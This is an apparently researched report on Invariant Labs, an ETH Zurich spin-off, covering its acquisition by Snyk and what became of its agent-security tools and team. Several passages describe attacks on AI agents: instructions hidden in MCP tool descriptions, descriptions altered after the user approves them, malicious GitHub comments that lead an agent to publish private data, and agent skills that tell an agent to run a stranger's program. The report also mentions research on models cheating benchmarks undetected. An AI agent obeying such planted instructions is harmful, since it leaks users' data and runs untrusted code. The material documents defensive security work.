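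The company's best-known findings concerned MCP. In April 2025 it described a weakness it called tool poisoning. An MCP server supplies a description of each of its tools, which the model reads but the user rarely sees in full. A malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions. The instructions can influence the agent before it opens any email, and can change how the agent uses tools from other servers. A server can also alter a description after the user has approved it. The 2024 paper's traces contained messages, tool calls and tool results but no tool descriptions, so a rule that checked the trace for untrusted text would have missed the source of the attack.

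The company released MCP-scan that same month. It examines the tool descriptions on a user's computer for hidden instructions and warns when a description has changed. Later versions could also record and restrict an agent's live connections.

In May 2025 the company reported a problem with agents that use the MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting service. Anyone can comment on a public GitHub project. If an agent reads a malicious comment and has access to its user's private projects, it may copy private material somewhere public.

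The reply to this report was that GitHub's server had no bug, since it did what the agent asked with permissions the user had granted. The danger came from the combination of permissions, which let the same agent read strangers' text, read private data and publish. Invariant Labs agreed, and had itself written that GitHub could not solve the problem by correcting the server's code. It suggested a rule limiting an agent to one project per session, which would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from copying a harmless fix from one project to another.

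There is little evidence of how many people used these products. In April 2025 the company mentioned partnerships with "leading agent builders" but did not name them, and no customer's name seems to be public. The only known figures are GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again and which do not measure use. A copy of the company's GitHub page from November 2025, after the sale to Snyk, shows 1,235 stars for MCP-scan, 359 for the repository that contained Guardrails and 40 for Explorer. Some of these stars date from Snyk's ownership, but they suggest that programmers were far more interested in the company's MCP security tool than in its debugging software.

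## The sale to Snyk and what followed

Snyk announced on 24 June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs. The company had been registered about 15 months earlier, and Fischer had announced that it was an ETH spin-off about ten months earlier. DeepCode, the earlier company from Vechev's laboratory, had stayed independent for about four years before Snyk bought it.

The buyer was Snyk Ltd., according to Fallegger (2025), a lawyer at VISCHER. The firm advised Snyk on this purchase, as it had on the purchase of DeepCode. Another Swiss law firm, Wenger Vieli (2025), advised the shareholders of Invariant Labs but did not name them. Since the shareholders were the sellers, they probably sold their shares rather than the company's individual assets, such as software and contracts. After a share sale, the company continues to exist under its new owner and keeps its staff, code and obligations.

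Neither side published the terms, as CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition* confirmed. The price could still come out, because Snyk files accounts in Britain. Calcalist's *Snyk’s growth slows sharply in 2024, hits $278 million in revenue* used one such filing to report that Snyk had paid $32.7 million for Enso Security and $2.9 million for Helios in earlier acquisitions. Previous estimates for Helios were much higher, which is a good reason to distrust any guess about the price of Invariant Labs.

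### A team or a set of products?

In its press release, Snyk said it was acquiring a team of researchers, their knowledge of how attackers target agents, and Guardrails. It credited Invariant with discovering and naming "tool poisoning" and "MCP rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. McKay, Snyk's chief executive, said customers could now use a single platform to deal with weaknesses in both ordinary applications and agents. Danny Allan, Snyk's chief technology officer, told Calcalist around the same time that buyers wanted comprehensive platforms rather than separate tools. If Allan was right, a small company with a few specialized tools would have struggled to sell them alone.

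Fischer said the reason for joining Snyk was that the two companies thought alike. Fischer described agents as "a powerful new class of software" that needed more oversight and stronger guarantees than traditional approaches offered, and called this mindset "deeply aligned" with Snyk's mission. That explains the choice of buyer better than the decision to sell after 15 months. Invariant Labs had no known investors, customers or sales staff, while Snyk had about 4,500 customers. Access to those customers may well have been part of the attraction, although Fischer did not say so.

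SiliconANGLE wrote that the deal was "not solely a talent acquisition", and there is some support for this. On the day of the announcement, Snyk listed four Invariant products (Guardrails, Explorer, Gateway and MCP-scan) and said that its own product, Snyk Code, could help with the code analysis that Guardrails performed. It was not clear which product mattered most, since SiliconANGLE called Explorer the company's main offering while Snyk listed Guardrails first.

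The case that Snyk bought the company for its people is stronger. Much of the software was already open source, and the Apache license on MCP-scan and Explorer lets any company use the code commercially for free. Snyk could have built on it without buying anything, though it would not have had the people who understood it best. Snyk's announcement also listed five areas of research that the team had led: LMQL; DOMINO; prompt sketching, in which a model fills several blanks in a template; model arithmetic, which combines language models by formula to adjust qualities such as the formality of the output; and a study of how models can cheat on benchmarks without detection. Four of the five appear among the papers that Beurer-Kellner lists from doctoral work at ETH. The research was public and none of the five areas was about attacks on agents, so the list makes little sense as a set of assets,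 but it describes well what the team could do.

Wenger Vieli, the sellers' law firm, likewise said Snyk gained "a highly specialized research team". Both law firms assigned employment lawyers to the deal, which would be normal in either kind of purchase.

Snyk described some of the research inaccurately. In its announcement, it said that attackers could use the weakness in GitHub's MCP server to run malicious code, but Invariant Labs had reported a leak of private data through an agent with too many permissions.

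### Did the deal create Snyk Labs?

Snyk launched its research unit, Snyk Labs, on 28 May (Snyk, 2025), almost four weeks before it announced the purchase of Invariant Labs. Its press release about the purchase called the deal "a major advancement" for the unit. CRN quoted that phrase but also reported, attributing the claim to Snyk, that the company was "leveraging the acquisition to establish Snyk Labs". The press release described Snyk Labs as "new", which CRN most likely misread.

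The purchase gave Snyk Labs a team that had already spent a year working on attacks on AI agents. At its launch, the unit had planned an inventory of the AI models inside a customer's software and a registry of the risks of individual models. Snyk had mentioned agents among the systems that needed new defenses, but neither of these first projects dealt with attacks on them. Companies usually negotiate a purchase for longer than four weeks, so Snyk may have planned the unit with Invariant Labs in mind.

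### Control of the Swiss company

The change of control appeared in the commercial register eight weeks after the announcement. A notice of 19 August 2025, reproduced by Moneyhouse, records that Fischer, previously the board's president, and Beurer-Kellner had left the board and were no longer managing directors. Peter McKay joined the board as president and Kenneth MacAskill as a member. Hélène Hornecker, who lives near Zurich, was authorised to sign alone for the company but did not join the board.

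This usually happens when a larger company buys a small one, because the new owner wants its own people to hold the legal powers. It doesn't show that Fischer or Beurer-Kellner left their jobs, since a person can lead research at a subsidiary without being a director.

On 15 October the company moved its registered address to the Zurich offices of Westhive, a shared workspace provider, where 39 other active companies were registered. A January 2026 copy of the Moneyhouse profile still listed Invariant Labs AG as active, at least six months after the sale. No later record seems to be available, so whether the company still exists in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

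Snyk has another Swiss company, Snyk Switzerland AG, which could in principle absorb Invariant Labs AG. Snyk Switzerland's former officers include Vechev, Raychev and Paskalev, so it is almost certainly DeepCode under a new name. In May 2026, OnlineInfo.ch's *SNYK Switzerland AG* listed it as active, with McKay and MacAskill on the board, and did not mention a merger with Invariant Labs AG. Invariant Labs AG could remain a separate company for years, perhaps under a different name, if Snyk treats it like DeepCode, its first Zurich purchase.

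McKay has since stepped down as chief executive of Snyk. According to The Stack, he announced a search for a successor with "deep roots in product innovation and AI", and Snyk's page *Peter McKay* now describes him as an adviser and former chief executive. The board of Invariant Labs AG may have changed again as a result.

### Where the people went

Most of the original team was still working together in 2026. On 27 May, Beurer-Kellner, Aleksei Kudrinskii, Marco Milanta, Kristian Bonde Nielsen, Hemang Sarkar and Liran Tal published a technical report on threats from agent skills. All of them except Tal were on Invariant Labs' earlier team page, where Fischer was the only other person listed. Tal was on neither version of that page.

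A skill is a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a new task, such as analyzing data. A malicious skill resembles tool poisoning, because the agent reads the instructions and tends to follow them. For example, a skill for making charts could tell the agent to download and run a program from a stranger's website. The malicious part may be an ordinary English sentence, which software that looks only for harmful code would miss.

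A version on Snyk's research site, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, covers 3,984 skills from public marketplaces. The researchers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, and some of the malicious skills were still available at publication. They also found at least one critical security problem in about 530 of the skills (13.4 percent). Most of these were probably not attacks, since the category also includes mistakes such as exposed passwords.

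Snyk's product page *Evo Agent Scan* advertises the much more alarming figures of "1467 malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36 percent of skills. But 1,467 is 36.8 percent of 3,984, so both figures may come from a single count of skills that the scanner flagged for some kind of problem. The 76 confirmed cases are the safer figure for actual malice. Snyk also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the report together with a new version of its scanner that could check skills.

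Beurer-Kellner's website still describes a job on agent security "at Invariant", though the page lists papers from 2026. Either Snyk's team has kept the old name informally or Beurer-Kellner has not updated the sentence. Given the report on Snyk's site, Beurer-Kellner was very probably working for Snyk in the first half of 2026. The collaboration with ETH also continued. Tramèr and Beurer-Kellner are both authors of *Trojan Hippo*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use an agent's memory to steal data. Another paper from that year, *Skill-Inject*, measures how vulnerable agents are to malicious skill files.

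Fischer is harder to trace, and no public record seems to show whether Fischer is still at Snyk. Snyk's page for a webinar held after the purchase, *Preparing to Secure the Future of AI*, lists "Marc Fisher" as a presenter and "Formerly CEO" of Invariant Labs, without a title at Snyk. This suggests that the Invariant Labs website, which still called Fischer chief executive in September 2025, was out of date. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner co-wrote *CommandSans*, a 2025 paper on removing injected instructions from what an agent reads. Fischer is not an author of the 2026 skills report, but a manager still at Snyk might not be named as one. Balunović had left before the sale.

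### What became of the tools

MCP-scan is now Snyk Agent Scan. Snyk does not present it as a renamed product, but there is good evidence that it is one. The program still saves its results in a folder called ".mcp-scan". According to ecosyste.ms, its code repository dates from 7 April 2025, the month Invariant Labs released MCP-scan and more than two months before Snyk announced the purchase. Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, a review of the tool, lists Invariant Labs' announcement of MCP-scan among its sources.

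The repository was still under Invariant Labs' name in November 2025, with 1,235 stars. By late August 2026 it was under Snyk's name and had 2,958. The latest code change was on 26 August, so Snyk was maintaining it.

Agent Scan covers more than its predecessor did. Snyk says the tool finds the MCP servers and skills a user has installed for 13 agents and programming tools, then checks them for injected instructions, malware and careless handling of sensitive data. Agent Scan can read the tool descriptions of a server on the user's computer only by starting that server, which means running a command that might be malicious. It therefore shows the user each command and asks for permission first.

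Agent Scan has also become more closely tied to Snyk. Users need a Snyk account, and the tool sends skills and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis, though not the contents of the agent's tool calls. The code is still under the Apache license, but Snyk does not accept outside contributions. For corporate customers, Agent Scan can run in the background on employees' computers and report to Evo, Snyk's newer product for AI security. Snyk labels the version offered as part of Evo an "experimental preview".

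The software seems to have lost its ability to restrict an agent while it works. In November 2025 the repository's description still said that it could "constrain, log and scan" MCP connections. By August 2026 the description mentioned only a security scanner, and the current instructions include commands for scanning and inspecting but none for restricting an agent. That restriction was the part closest to the company's original idea, a policy that stops a forbidden action before it happens. A scanner can warn that a tool looks dangerous, but it does not check what the agent later does with that tool.

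Guardrails, the main product based on that idea, shows little public activity. In May 2026 its repository still belonged to Invariant Labs, and MeshKore's directory entry, *invariant*, listed its last activity as 12 January. The package's download page, Invariant Labs' *invariant ai*, still calls it an open-source project by Invariant Labs. The latest known update to Explorer was in October 2025. Snyk may have used code or ideas from both in Evo, where outsiders would not necessarily recognize them. Judging by the public versions, though, Snyk kept the team and one of the four products and let at least two of the others become largely inactive. It therefore seems to have bought the company mainly for its people, with MCP-scan as the important exception.

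### Snyk's job cuts

Tech.eu's *Snyk laid off over 200 employees, revenues top $300M* (2026) reported on 1 October that Snyk had laid off more than 200 employees. This was about 13 percent of a workforce of roughly 1,550, a figure that Globes' *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* (2026) took from LinkedIn in June. It is unclear whether the 200 include the roughly 90 people in the Globes headline.

Globes reported that the June cuts were in Snyk's American offices and in Israel, and did not mention Zurich or Invariant Labs. It connected Snyk's difficulties to competition from AI companies, in particular a February update that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search code for security flaws. Evo was part of Snyk's response, so the Zurich team's scanner belonged to a business that Snyk was trying to build up. This may have given the team some protection, but no known source reports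 whether either set of cuts affected it. The skills report appeared in May, before both announcements, so it doesn't show whether the team was affected. The August update to Agent Scan shows that someone at Snyk was still working on the tool after the June cuts, but not who.
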